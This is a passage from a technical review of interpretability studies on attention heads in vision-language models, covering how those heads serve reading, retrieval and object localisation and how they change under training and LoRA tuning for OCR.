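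This shows that the evidence heads matter more for these questions, but not that OCR heads are unimportant. Baek and colleagues saw a clear effect in Qwen2-VL-7B only after masking 20 OCR heads, so masking only five could easily miss their contribution. Results also varied widely between the datasets included in the average. On Qasper, which asks about scientific papers, removing the evidence heads lowered F1 from 28.4 to 18.8, while on a mathematical dataset the intact model scored only 3.5.

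### Different components for the same task

The strongest evidence against shared mechanisms comes from a broader comparison by Nikankin and colleagues, who gave three models the same five kinds of task in text and in images: counting objects, arithmetic, ordering objects by position, recalling facts and judging sentiment. For each version, they looked for a minimal circuit, selecting components by estimating how much the answer would change if they replaced each component's activity with its activity on a prompt that had a different answer.

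They divided each circuit into three parts according to where its components work: at the data (the image or its text equivalent), at the question, or at the last position before the answer. To measure overlap they used intersection over union, the same calculation as Jaccard similarity, and corrected it for chance:

normalised overlap = (measured overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

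If two circuits have a Jaccard similarity of 0.44 and random circuits of the same sizes have 0.10, the normalised overlap is (0.44 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.38. The average normalised overlap was 0.38 at the last position, 0.12 at the question and close to zero at the data. Overall, the text and image versions shared 18% of their components.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found considerable overlap in attention from the question, but the two studies measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues average the overlap for attention heads with that for individual MLP neurons, so the overlap for heads alone could be higher than the reported figures. Their circuits also include the components needed to count objects or do arithmetic, whereas a retrieval score picks out only heads that attend to the evidence.

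Only the arithmetic task uses an image of printed text, such as "56 + 14" in black on white. The model must calculate the result as well as read the digits, so even this task is not transcription. The overlap of 0.38 at the last position is the most relevant figure for copying, because OCR and retrieval scores measure what heads do as the model writes. The near-zero overlap at the data positions is weak evidence about these heads, because they read from those positions later.

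Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether different components could perform the same function. They swapped corresponding parts of the text and image circuits and measured how well the mixed circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. Swapping the parts at the question positions or the last position made little difference, but swapping those at the data positions reduced performance to about the level of random components.

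Two sets of components can overlap very little and still be interchangeable. A low Jaccard similarity between OCR heads and retrieval heads therefore does not by itself show that reading and retrieval work differently, because a model could use partly different heads to carry out the same operation. One head could also serve different operations, since it can pass on different content depending on where it attends.

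### What could explain the remaining differences

The different tasks may explain the different results. Baek and colleagues asked for short answers hidden in several images, while Huangfu and colleagues had the models transcribe whole passages. Transcription may more closely resemble copying a needle, because both involve reproducing a sequence token by token. A passkey, by contrast, has only a few digits, and the main difficulty is finding it.

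Yet the difference in tasks could also have produced the opposite result. Baek and colleagues used the same tests for text and images, which should make overlap easier to find. Huangfu and colleagues compared two quite different tasks and still found a strong correspondence. Li and colleagues also kept the task the same and found high overlap with short answers, so answer length alone cannot explain the low values.

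The scoring method matters too, but some choices seem to matter more than others. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, point out that most methods average attention from a set of tokens to the evidence, and differ mainly in three respects:

- whether they start from the question or from the output;
- whether they count only the strongest attention or add up all the attention on the evidence;
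- how they combine the results from different examples.

They varied each choice in four models that had to give the coordinates of an object described in words, then removed the 20 top-scoring heads. Removing the heads found by starting from the output did much more damage than removing those found by starting from the question. The other two choices made little difference.

The finding comes from locating objects, so it may not apply to reading. If it does apply, the heads that Li and colleagues select using the question need not be the ones that matter most when the model writes. The finding would not explain why Baek and colleagues disagree with Huangfu and colleagues, since both groups start from the output and count only the strongest attention. Their scoring differs mainly in the size of the evidence area and the use of thresholds or ranks.

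The model family probably explains some of the remaining difference. Baek and colleagues used the same method on both of their models, but the similarity was more than twice as high in Qwen2-VL-7B as in InternVL2-8B. Huangfu and colleagues compared OCR and retrieval heads only in Qwen models, and Li and colleagues only in Qwen and Gemma models, so none of the high overlaps comes from an InternVL model.

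In newer versions of these models, Sun and colleagues found that the heads with high attention to relevant visual evidence formed a small group in Qwen3-VL but were spread over nearly the whole decoder in InternVL3.5. They suggest that InternVL's larger vision encoder gives the decoder visual tokens that more heads can use directly, but they do not test this. If reading also involves more heads in InternVL2-8B, its OCR set could be much larger than its retrieval set, which would lower the Jaccard similarity between them.

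The effect of model size is harder to assess. A model with 2 billion parameters has fewer heads, so each may have to serve more tasks, which would fit the high overlaps in the two small Qwen models. But the six models that Li and colleagues tested have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and their heads for text and rendered text still overlapped by 0.79 on average, so larger models can evidently share heads for finding written evidence. Testing whether they also share heads for transcribing it would require applying Huangfu and colleagues' per-character scoring to a larger model, such as Qwen2-VL-7B.

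## What else the same heads do

Copying text from a prompt and reading text from an image are similar tasks, so it is unsurprising that they share heads. Images without text provide a stricter test of whether OCR heads are specific to reading. Feucht and colleagues ran this test, concluded that the heads translate many kinds of image content into words, and renamed them verbalization heads. Huangfu and colleagues instead removed heads that serve both reading and text retrieval, and found that the model could still tell which objects were in a photograph.

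### Pointing the heads at other things

The two highest-scoring OCR heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attend to different things depending on the prompt. One of Feucht and colleagues' images contains a mouse, a lifesaver and the subtitle "[steamboat sound]". Both heads attend to the subtitle when the model is asked for a transcription, to the mouse when it is asked which animal is in the image, and to the lifesaver when it is asked what colour the lifesaver is. The model answers the last two questions with "Mouse" and "White".

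Attention alone does not show that the heads supply those answers, but an experiment gives stronger evidence. When researchers forced the top 10% of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers", and when they redirected the same heads to a branch, it wrote "branch". They changed only where these heads attended, so the new words must depend on what the heads took from those patches. These are individual demonstrations, without a success rate over many patches.

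The OCR heads also overlap with two groups that other researchers found by different methods. Filter heads pick out the items in a text that fit a request. The text-only model underlying Qwen3-VL-2B has 11 of them, and six are among the 45 top OCR heads of Qwen3-VL-2B, compared with about one expected by chance. Gaze heads attend to the part of an image that the model is describing. Three of the 10 gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-2B are also OCR heads, as are 29 of the 100 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Both overlaps are about three times what chance would give. The true excess may be smaller, because the chance figures assume that the heads are spread evenly over the layers, while the OCR heads are concentrated in late ones.

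### Turning the heads into a lens

Redirecting attention takes a separate run of the model for every patch. Feucht and colleagues found a quicker method that uses only the heads' value and output matrices, which determine what a head passes on from a position it attends to. They multiply the two matrices for each head and add up the results over the top 10% of heads:

L = Σₕ W_V⁽ʰ⁾ W_O⁽ʰ⁾

For any internal vector a, the verbalization lens then gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary:

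lens(a) = softmax(W_U norm(aL))

This is the logit lens with one extra step, the multiplication by L. It approximates what the heads would output if each gave all its attention to that one vector. The toy head from the "bike" example gave the foliage patch only 0.047 of its attention, so the foliage hardly affected the answer. The lens leaves out the attention weights and shows the patch's full contribution, (0, 3), which favours "tree".

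Unlike the real heads, the lens can apply a head from a late layer to a vector from an early one, and it skips all the processing that later layers would normally do. It still gives sensible words. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a patch showing the printed word "PATHWAY" yields "pathway" and a patch of cloud yields "cloud". The Qwen models often give the words in Chinese.

The lens works even at layer 0, on the visual tokens as they enter the decoder, where the ordinary logit lens gives mostly noise. This suggests that the encoder and projector already supply information about both objects and text that a single matrix can translate into words. The result does not show that the decoder uses this information that early, because the heads in L are mostly in late layers and never read layer-0 vectors in normal operation.

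Feucht and colleagues also compared their verbalization lens with LatentLens, which labels a visual token by finding the most similar vectors in a large collection taken from text. They had GPT-5 judge whether at least one of the top five words for a patch related to the image. The two methods did about equally well in three models. In LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where LatentLens has trouble with the early and middle layers, the verbalization lens scored 40.5 percentage points higher on average.

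### Detecting objects and locating them

A few well-chosen patches can make a lens look better than it is, so the researchers also tested it on COCO, a large set of photographs with labelled objects. For each object whose name is a single token, they took up to 512 photographs with the object and an equal number without it. They used the highest probability that the lens gave the object's name at any visual token as the confidence that the object was present.

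This measure separated the two groups of photographs almost perfectly at every layer tested, while the ordinary logit lens gave clearly different probabilities only in late layers. A lens built from all the attention heads also ranked the photographs well, but it gave the correct names lower probabilities. Detecting objects is therefore not unique to the OCR heads, which mainly strengthen the signal.

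Locating the objects was much harder. Feucht and colleagues mapped the probability of an object's name at each visual token and compared the map with the object's true outline. Mean IoU measures the overlap between the outline and the tokens whose probability exceeds a cut-off, and mean average precision measures how well the probabilities rank the object's tokens above the rest. Both have a maximum of 1.

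| Model and measure | Verbalization lens | Logit lens | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mean IoU | 0.190 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mean precision | 0.407 | 0.374 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mean IoU | 0.249 | 0.223 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mean precision | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.224 |

An object covered 15.7% of the visual tokens on average, so marking every token as part of the object would give a mean IoU of roughly 0.16. The verbalization lens scores only slightly higher than that in the larger model. In the smaller one, its mean precision is practically the same as the logit lens's. The clearest difference is in mean precision between the OCR heads and random heads, which suggests that the OCR heads carry more information about where objects are than most heads.

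The researchers suggest that low scores may arise partly because some visual tokens store general information about the whole image. For one such token in Qwen3-VL-8B, the lens gives "outdoors". If this is common, the word the lens gives for a patch may describe something elsewhere in the picture. The lens can still be precise in individual cases. In one photograph with a mobile phone and a landline, the English word "phone" marks both, while the Chinese word for a mobile phone marks only the mobile.

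### Replacing an ant with an iPod

To find out whether the model uses the information that the lens reveals, Feucht and colleagues ran the lens in reverse. For a word c with vector u_c in the unembedding matrix, they looked for a vector v_c that L would turn into u_c:

v_c = u_c L⁺

L⁺ is an approximate inverse of L. An exact inverse would greatly amplify directions that L almost erases, so the researchers kept only the strongest directions, which account for 60% of the sum of L's squared singular values. When they kept all the directions, the edits had no effect.

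They then replaced one concept with another in the visual tokens at every layer:

λ = (a · v_old) / |v_old|²

a′ = a − λ v_old + αλ v_new

Here λ measures how strongly the old concept is present in the vector a, and α sets the strength of the new one. Suppose v_old is (1, 0), v_new is (0, 1) and α is 4. A patch with the vector (3, 1) has λ = 3 and becomes (0, 13). A patch with the vector (0, 1) has λ = 0 and stays the same. The edit therefore affects mainly the patches that contain the old concept, so nobody has to mark where the object is.

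After the researchers replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod with the ant's reddish-brown colour, resting on a green plant stem. After they replaced "tractor" with "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to look like a classic car. Its description combined the revolver with the wheels, number plate and driver that were still in the image.

They tested such edits on 256 photographs and had another model, o4-mini, rate how prominent the old and new concepts were in the descriptions, how much else had changed and whether the text was coherent. Edits made with the lens worked better than edits that used the words' unembedding vectors directly. The lens edits worked best with α above 1, but α = 10 changed the rest of the description too much.

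The edits are good evidence that the model uses these directions when it describes a picture, but weaker evidence about the OCR heads, because every head in the decoder can read the edited visual tokens. The iPod could get into the description through heads that don't read text. Repeating the edit with the OCR heads switched off would show how much of its effect passes through them.

### Recognising objects without the shared heads

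Huangfu and colleagues tested whether reading heads are needed for recognising objects by removing them. They used POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. From Qwen2-VL-2B they removed the heads that had met the thresholds for both OCR and text retrieval, and compared the result with 20 random sets matched by layer. The drops in accuracy are in percentage points:

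| Heads shared with text retrieval | Number removed | Drop in accuracy | Drop with random heads | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text OCR | 12 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.143 |
| Table OCR | 15 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.667 |
| Formula OCR | 6 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.381 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. These sets are smaller than the top-20 sets in most of the reading tests, but even small sets can damage reading in this model. Removing only its top five formula heads lowered CDM from 0.959 to 0.705, and removing its top five table heads lowered TEDS from 0.613 to 0.428. These five-head sets are not identical to those in the POPE test, but the contrast between the results makes it unlikely that the shared heads are generally important for vision.

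However, POPE is a poor test of verbalization because its questions already name the object and the model only has to answer "yes" or "no". A head that turns a picture of a mouse into the word "mouse" may contribute little to answering whether there is a mouse.

Feucht and colleagues' ablation of Qwen3-VL-2B fits this explanation. Removing the top OCR heads did not affect the model's yes-or-no and number answers about photographs, but it hurt performance on questions with other answers, such as "Mexican" for a type of food, slightly more than removing random heads did.

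The two studies therefore agree where their tests are most alike. Their other results are hard to compare because Huangfu and colleagues removed 2% to 4% of the heads in one model, choosing them by attention, while Feucht and colleagues removed up to about 10% in another, choosing them by output. Huangfu and colleagues also acknowledge that their result does not show that the heads are involved only in copying.

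The small effect on open questions is harder to reconcile with the idea that these heads are the model's main route from images to words. If they were, removing the top 10%, which stopped the model transcribing altogether, should also have caused it serious trouble in naming food. One possible explanation is that the model can often name an object from a general impression of the scene, which other heads can supply, but has to read a random printed word from one particular place. The heads could then put many things into words, but the model would need them mainly for text. Asking "What animal is this?" after removing Huangfu and colleagues' shared heads would be a more informative test than POPE.

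### Heads that find objects

Park and colleagues started instead from a task without text, the object-locating task described earlier, and looked for the heads it needs. They scored each head by the average share of its attention that falls inside the box around the object as the model writes the coordinates. They call the 20 highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads. These make up between 1.7% and 2.6% of all heads in the four models they studied most closely.

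Removing these heads almost destroyed the ability to locate objects. The table gives accuracy on RefCOCO, a benchmark of photographs with descriptions of the objects in them.

| Model | Intact | Visual retrieval heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 7.5% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 20.4% | 91.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 8.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 32.1% | 88.9% |

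In seven further models, accuracy fell to between 5.0% and 21.4%. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B made errors, it nearly always still wrote a valid box but put it in the wrong place. As with OCR heads, the damage could increase abruptly as more heads were removed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.3% without its top five visual retrieval heads but 9.7% without its top ten.

The same heads also matter for questions that do not ask for coordinates. Removing them lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 78.2% to 36.9% on Spatial457, which asks about objects in artificial scenes, from 88.4% to 74.5% on a counting test, and from 66.5% to 43.0% on MathVista, which combines mathematics with pictures. Removing random heads did not lower its score by more than 4.6 points on any of the seven benchmarks. In one example, a model without its visual retrieval heads wrongly answered "No" when asked whether any purple jets were visible.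 Yes-or-no questions about objects can therefore depend on a small set of heads, which makes the null result on POPE more meaningful.

Visual retrieval heads might still be largely the same as OCR heads. Park and colleagues removed both kinds, along with several others, and found that the visual retrieval heads mattered most for locating objects in RefCOCO photographs. They conclude that these heads form a distinct set, but they selected the heads using RefCOCO itself, which gave these heads an advantage over those chosen for other tasks. Two sets that shared half their heads could produce the same result. They do not report how many heads the sets share, or whether models can still transcribe text without their visual retrieval heads.

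The positions of the heads are only weak evidence about whether visual retrieval heads and OCR heads are the same. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top 20 visual retrieval heads for RefCOCO are all in layers 17 to 23 of 36, while the OCR heads with the highest logit-lens scores are in late layers. The logit lens tends to favour late layers, so the scoring methods could account for much of that difference.

The ranking by Sun and colleagues covered documents, photographs and videos. They call the highest-scoring heads context-aware retrieval (CoRe) heads. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the top 5% on each dataset contains about 58 heads, and about 30 heads were in the top 5% on all four datasets. So roughly half of the heads that find evidence in documents also find objects in photographs and events in videos.

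These heads matter for answering questions about long documents. Removing the top five lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMLongBench from about 45.3% to 27.0%, and removing 30 lowered it to below 7%. Removing the lowest-ranked heads had little effect. Sun and colleagues do not compare CoRe heads with OCR heads. They score attention from the question, so their results are more about finding the right place than transcribing what is there.

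The heads that Li and colleagues found with needle tests also matter for other tasks. They removed the same set of heads from Qwen3-VL-8B as in their long-document test, then gave the model questions about diagrams, mathematics and university subjects. Accuracy fell by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and by 38.8 points when it wrote out its reasoning first. When asked about a gas turbine, the model replied that it did not have enough information, even though the prompt included the diagram. The set includes heads for both text and pictures, so the drop does not show how much the text heads contribute on their own.

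### Saving memory with heads found by reading

If heads found with a reading task also matter for other images, they should be useful in applications beyond reading. *SparseMM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used them to decide how much memory each head should get for the KV cache. This cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them as it writes, and it becomes very large when the input contains thousands of visual tokens.

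To choose the heads, Wang and colleagues had models transcribe 1,000 artificial images of text. They counted hits much as Huangfu and colleagues did, but gave more weight to hits on smaller regions of the image. Fewer than 5% of heads scored highly. The researchers call these visual heads because reading was only a convenient way to find them. It was convenient because each written word corresponds to an exact place in the image, whereas the box around an object also contains a lot of background.

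SparseMM then divides a fixed amount of cache among the heads in three steps:

1. Every head keeps the 32 most recent tokens.
2. The method divides 10% of the remaining space equally.
3. It divides the rest in proportion to the heads' scores.

Suppose four heads have room for 1,024 tokens in total, and their shares of the total score are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first step gives each head 32 places, and the second gives each another 22.4. The third divides the remaining 806.4 according to the heads' shares, so they end up with about 619, 216, 135 and 54 places. Each head fills its places with the tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt.

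On DocVQA, Qwen2-VL-7B kept its full performance with space for an average of 256 tokens per head, about 5.3% of the average input. DocVQA tests reading, so the result is weak evidence about other uses. MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark of general questions about images, is more relevant. The table compares SparseMM on Qwen2-VL-7B with a version that gives every head equal space.

| Average tokens kept per head | Space divided by score | Space divided equally |
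|---|---|---|
| 256 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| 128 | 81.5 | 79.3 |
| 96 | 81.4 | 77.6 |
| 64 | 80.3 | 74.6 |
| 48 | 77.9 | 73.9 |

The scores make no difference when memory is plentiful, but they improve results by up to 5.7 points when it is short. Heads found by transcription therefore seem to carry information that general questions require. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing heads by having the model name objects in COCO photographs. This selection differed more from those based on text datasets than those did from one another, and the method worked less well. They attribute this to the less precise match between objects and patches.

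With a 32,000-token input, the method reduced peak memory for one LLaVA-NeXT model from 32.87 to 17.38 gigabytes and made it generate text 1.87 times as fast. The method saved only about 2 gigabytes on Qwen2-VL-7B, because groups of that model's heads already share keys and values.

Sun and colleagues used CoRe heads to speed up video processing. They let only the top heads attend to the whole input and restricted the others to a limited window. With 4.3% of heads attending to the whole input, Qwen3-VL-8B processed it 2.2 times as fast as the full model did, and its average score on a video benchmark fell only from 65.8 to 64.8. Sun and colleagues did not compare these results with a random choice of heads, so it is unclear how much they depend on choosing the CoRe heads.

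### Ranking pages by attention

These heads can also be used to find the pages of a document that are relevant to a question. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B a question together with the pages of a document, up to 200 at a time, and ranked the pages by how much attention they received from the question. They averaged the attention over the combined set of heads they had removed in their ablations and applied the "N/A" correction described earlier. The model needed no further training.

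The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top-ranked item contained the evidence, averaged over ten kinds of document. Layout elements are parts of a page, such as a paragraph, table or chart.

| Method | Pages | Layout elements |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing retrieval system | 57.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, all heads | 61.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, selected heads | 64.7 | 39.0 |

The selected heads beat the best existing system by 7.7 points on pages. Using the model's attention at all accounts for 4.8 of those points, and choosing the right heads adds the other 2.9. The results also depend on the model. With Gemma3-12B, selecting heads raised the page score from 49.4 to 51.8, still below the best existing system. Even with Qwen3-VL-8B, existing systems were better at finding layout elements in laws, government documents and news.

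Another limitation is the computation the method needs for each question. Most search systems convert each page into vectors once and reuse them, while this method runs a large model over all the candidate pages every time. Li and colleagues did not fully measure the difference in speed or memory, but they expect conventional systems to remain preferable when many people search the same collection.

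## How training changes the heads

Most vision-language models begin as text-only language models. Developers attach a vision encoder, train the combined model on images, and sometimes train it further on transcription. If reading needed its own heads, one of these training stages would have to produce them, whereas if OCR heads are mostly copying heads reused to read text in images, they should already exist in the language model and stay in place through both stages.

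### Heads inherited from the language model

The first evidence that retrieval heads carry over from a base model to models derived from it came from text-only models. Wu and colleagues compared the retrieval scores of base and derived models, head by head. The derived models included Llama-2-7B after extra training on long texts, Qwen1.5-14B after chat training, and Mixtral, a larger model that they presume was derived from Mistral-7B. Scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its derived model, but below 0.1 between model families.

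The correlation between families could be low even if they copy text in the same way, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so exchanging heads 3 and 7, along with their matrices, changes only their numbers. If two models are trained separately from random starting weights, the same kind of head will have the same number only by chance. A high correlation is therefore unlikely unless one model's heads came from the other's.

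Li and colleagues extended the comparison to a model that had also been trained on images. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B by attention from the question to the evidence, using 128 text-only examples because Qwen3-8B cannot take images. Of the top 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also in the top 58 of Qwen3-8B. Two random sets of 58 heads would share about three.

Training on images probably does not account for all of the other 12 heads. When Li and colleagues repeated the selection in Qwen3-VL-8B with new examples, about 3 of the 58 heads changed even though the model was the same. That leaves roughly nine that training might explain, although the two figures are not exactly comparable because the repeat used needle tests instead of the questions in the main comparison.

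Their second pair was Gemma 3 12B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Of the top 39 heads, 34 stayed the same, close to the 36 expected from a repeat with fresh examples. But the earlier version already takes images, so this pair does not test the effect of learning to process images. The overlap expected by chance is also higher than for Qwen, because Li and colleagues selected heads only from the layers that can attend to the whole input, which are one in six in Gemma 3. The 39 heads therefore come from a pool of about 128, and two random sets of that size would share about 12.

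Both comparisons concern finding text in text, but a rough calculation can extend them to images. In the six vision-language models that Li and colleagues tested, an average of 79% of the top heads for finding text were also top heads for finding text rendered as an image. If that average held for Qwen3-VL-8B, about 46 of its 58 text heads would also be rendered-text heads. Since 46 of the 58 text heads are inherited, at least 46 + 46 − 58 = 34 would be both inherited and rendered-text heads. More than half of the heads that find written evidence in images would then have been finding evidence in text before the model received any images.

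### The same heads with different encoders

Another test compares vision-language models that different organisations built from the same language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B both contain Qwen2.5-7B, while Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both contain Qwen3-8B. The models in each pair have different vision encoders, projectors and training. Park and colleagues list the 20 heads that matter most for locating objects in each of the four models. The first pair shares 15 of these heads and the second pair shares 18, whereas chance would produce an average overlap of less than one.

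Both models also depend on the heads at the shared positions. Park and colleagues took the top 20 heads from one model and switched off the heads at the same positions in its partner. In a third pair, built on Llama 3, this lowered accuracy at locating objects from 68.8% to zero in Magma-8B and from 85.8% to 5.8% in LLaVA-NeXT.

Neither developer specified which heads its model should use. Both models most likely ended up using the same ones because something in the language model had already suited those heads to the job. The heads may already have been retrieving text, or their weights may have been the easiest to adapt. Park and colleagues did not test the text-only parent models, so their result cannot distinguish these possibilities. Their result also concerns only objects, and nobody has published the same comparison for the heads that transcribe characters.

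Sun and colleagues infer instead that the arrangement of high-scoring heads depends on how developers add vision rather than on the language model. They found that these heads are few and localised in Qwen3-VL but more dispersed in LLaVA-OneVision, although both use a Qwen language model.

However, the two models contain different Qwen decoders. In their speed tests, Sun and colleagues gave full attention to 2.6%, 3.8% and 6.4% of the heads in LLaVA-OneVision, and to 1.7%, 2.6% and 4.3% of those in Qwen3-VL-8B. These percentages fit 20, 30 and 50 heads out of 784 in LLaVA-OneVision and 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Decoders with different numbers of heads cannot have started as the same network, so they did not inherit a common layout.

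InternVL3.5 is a better counterexample because its 8B version does start from the same language model as Qwen3-VL-8B, yet its high-scoring heads are spread over nearly the whole decoder. This spread is compatible with the 18 shared heads if the two models have the same strongest heads but InternVL3.5 has many more supporting ones. The ablations by Park and colleagues fit that explanation. InternVL3.5-8B still located 64.5% of objects with its top ten heads switched off, compared with 33.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The language model seems to determine which heads are strongest, while training on images influences how much the model depends on them.

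### Tuning two models for OCR

Huangfu and colleagues studied the next stage by tuning Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B for transcription. They used 12,000 examples of text, tables and formulas and went through them twice. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to selected matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) A B

Here W is an original d × k matrix, A is d × r, and B is r × k. The rank is r, and α sets the strength of the correction. Huangfu and colleagues used r = 32 and α = 64, so the factor α/r is 2.

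For an input vector x, the correction adds 2(xA)B to the output. The product xA contains only 32 numbers, so the correction can depend on at most 32 features of the input. If W is 1,536 × 1,536, it has about 2.36 million parameters, while A and B together have 98,304, about 4% as many.

The researchers then used the per-character method described earlier to score the heads on the same samples before and after tuning. The table also gives accuracy on the held-out pages. Lower is better for NED, and higher is better for TEDS and CDM.

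| Model and content | Accuracy before → after | Top-20 heads kept | Rank correlation, all heads | Heads above both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, text (NED) | 0.080 → 0.013 | 18 | 0.916 | 17 → 20 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, tables (TEDS) | 0.613 → 0.842 | 18 | 0.942 | 16 → 20 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, formulas (CDM) | 0.959 → 0.951 | 18 | 0.874 | 8 → 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, text (NED) | 0.012 → 0.019 | 17 | 0.935 | 27 → 33 |
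| Qwen3-VL-2B, tables (TEDS) | 0.773 → 0.926 | 20 | 0.937 | 26 → 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, formulas (CDM) | 0.969 → 0.976 | 19 | 0.895 | 18 → 15 |

After tuning for OCR, 17 to 20 of a model's top 20 heads remained in the top 20. In the untuned models, the top 20 OCR heads and the top 20 retrieval heads had 13 to 17 in common, so tuning for OCR changes the leading heads less than switching between the two tasks does. The rank correlations are also high, at 0.874 to 0.942, though inactive heads can inflate them.

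Larger changes in the heads do not go with larger improvements. Qwen3-VL-2B got much better at tables while its top 20 heads stayed exactly the same, so the improvement did not come from a change in which heads rank highest. Its top 20 lost the most heads on text, where its accuracy did not improve and its NED on all 400 samples got slightly worse, going from 0.0155 to 0.0168.

In Qwen2-VL-2B, Huangfu and colleagues also calculated the heads' average layer, weighted by score. It moved from 18.70 to 18.68 for text, from 18.75 to 18.70 for tables and from 17.23 to 17.57 for formulas, a shift of at most 0.34 layers. This and the stable top 20 together make a large move to other layers unlikely. The average alone would not show this, since equal gains in layers 10 and 26 would leave it near 18.

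### Scores that become more concentrated

The relative strengths of the heads did change in Qwen2-VL-2B. The top 20 heads' share of all OCR scores rose from 69.0% to 72.1% for text, from 66.8% to 68.7% for tables and from 84.4% to 86.4% for formulas. The number of heads in the top 20 for all three kinds of content rose from 12 to 14, while the number in the top 20 for exactly two fell from 9 to 5 and the number in the top 20 for only one rose from 6 to 8.

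Better transcription alone could account for some of the increase in individual scores, since the OCR score rises with a model's accuracy. This may explain why more heads passed the thresholds for text and tables in Qwen2-VL-2B. It does not readily explain the concentration, because a uniform increase would leave each head's share unchanged.

The changes also varied between individual heads. Head 1 in layer 17 and head 6 in layer 19 gained on all three kinds of content, while head 8 in layer 17 lost on all three. Huangfu and colleagues conclude that tuning redistributes strength within a group of heads that stays largely the same.

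### Removing the heads from both versions

A higher score does not show that a model relies on a head more, so Huangfu and colleagues ran what they call a cross-ranked ablation. They removed two sets of heads from each version of each model, the top heads before tuning and the top heads after tuning. The table gives the results for 20 heads, with the average of ten layer-matched random sets in the last column.

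| Model and content | Version tested | Intact | Top 20 before tuning removed | Top 20 after tuning removed | Random 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, text (NED) | Untuned | 0.080 | 0.415 | 0.632 | 0.149 |
| | Tuned | 0.013 | 0.273 | 0.508 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, tables (TEDS) | Untuned | 0.613 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.392 |
| | Tuned | 0.842 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 0.576 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, formulas (CDM) | Untuned | 0.959 | 0.334 | 0.497 | 0.952 |
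| | Tuned | 0.951 | 0.304 | 0.402 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, text (NED) | Untuned | 0.012 | 0.409 | 0.303 | 0.020 |
| | Tuned | 0.019 | 0.334 | 0.439 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, tables (TEDS) | Untuned | 0.773 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.518 |
| | Tuned | 0.926 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, formulas (CDM) | Untuned | 0.969 | 0.880 | 0.590 | 0.933 |
| | Tuned | 0.976 | 0.801 | 0.584 | 0.942 |

If tuning made the model rely on different heads, the heads that lead before tuning should matter more in the untuned model, and those that lead afterwards should matter more in the tuned one. This pattern is clear only for text in Qwen3-VL-2B. It also appears for tables in Qwen2-VL-2B, but the differences are tiny. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the leading heads for tables are the same before and after tuning, so the matching results for the two sets are not independent evidence.

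In the other three cases, the same set does more damage in both the untuned and tuned models. For text in Qwen2-VL-2B, it is the set chosen after tuning. This set shares 18 heads with the one chosen before tuning, and replacing the earlier set's other two heads with the later set's raises the untuned model's NED from 0.415 to 0.632. The two replacement heads were therefore already important before tuning, but the untuned scores ranked them too low.

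For formulas in Qwen3-VL-2B, the two top-20 sets differ by a single head. Exchanging that head lowers the untuned model's CDM from 0.880 to 0.590. The heads are so redundant that the others may be able to compensate for losing nineteen of them but not twenty. A difference in results between two top-20 sets can therefore depend on one head near the cut-off.

### How the result depends on the number of heads

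The effects of removing 5 or 10 heads show how much the conclusions depend on the cut-off. In the untuned Qwen3-VL-2B, removing 10 text heads did almost nothing, while removing 20 did severe damage. This pattern remained after tuning. Removing the top 10 heads raised the tuned model's NED only from 0.019 to 0.022, whichever set of heads Huangfu and colleagues used.

For formulas in Qwen2-VL-2B, the more damaging set changes with the cut-off. The table gives the CDM scores.

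| Heads removed | Untuned, set from before tuning | Untuned, set from after tuning | Tuned, set from before tuning | Tuned, set from after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.705 | 0.678 | 0.709 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 0.629 | 0.477 | 0.610 | 0.431 |
| 20 | 0.334 | 0.497 | 0.304 | 0.402 |

Removing the top 5 or 10 heads does more damage with the post-tuning set, but removing the top 20 does more with the pre-tuning set. Huangfu and colleagues report that the pre-tuning heads remain more damaging for formulas, but this is true only when 20 are removed. In the untuned model, removing heads 11 to 20 of the post-tuning set does no further harm, and CDM rises slightly. The test used 78 formulas, so some of these differences may be noise.

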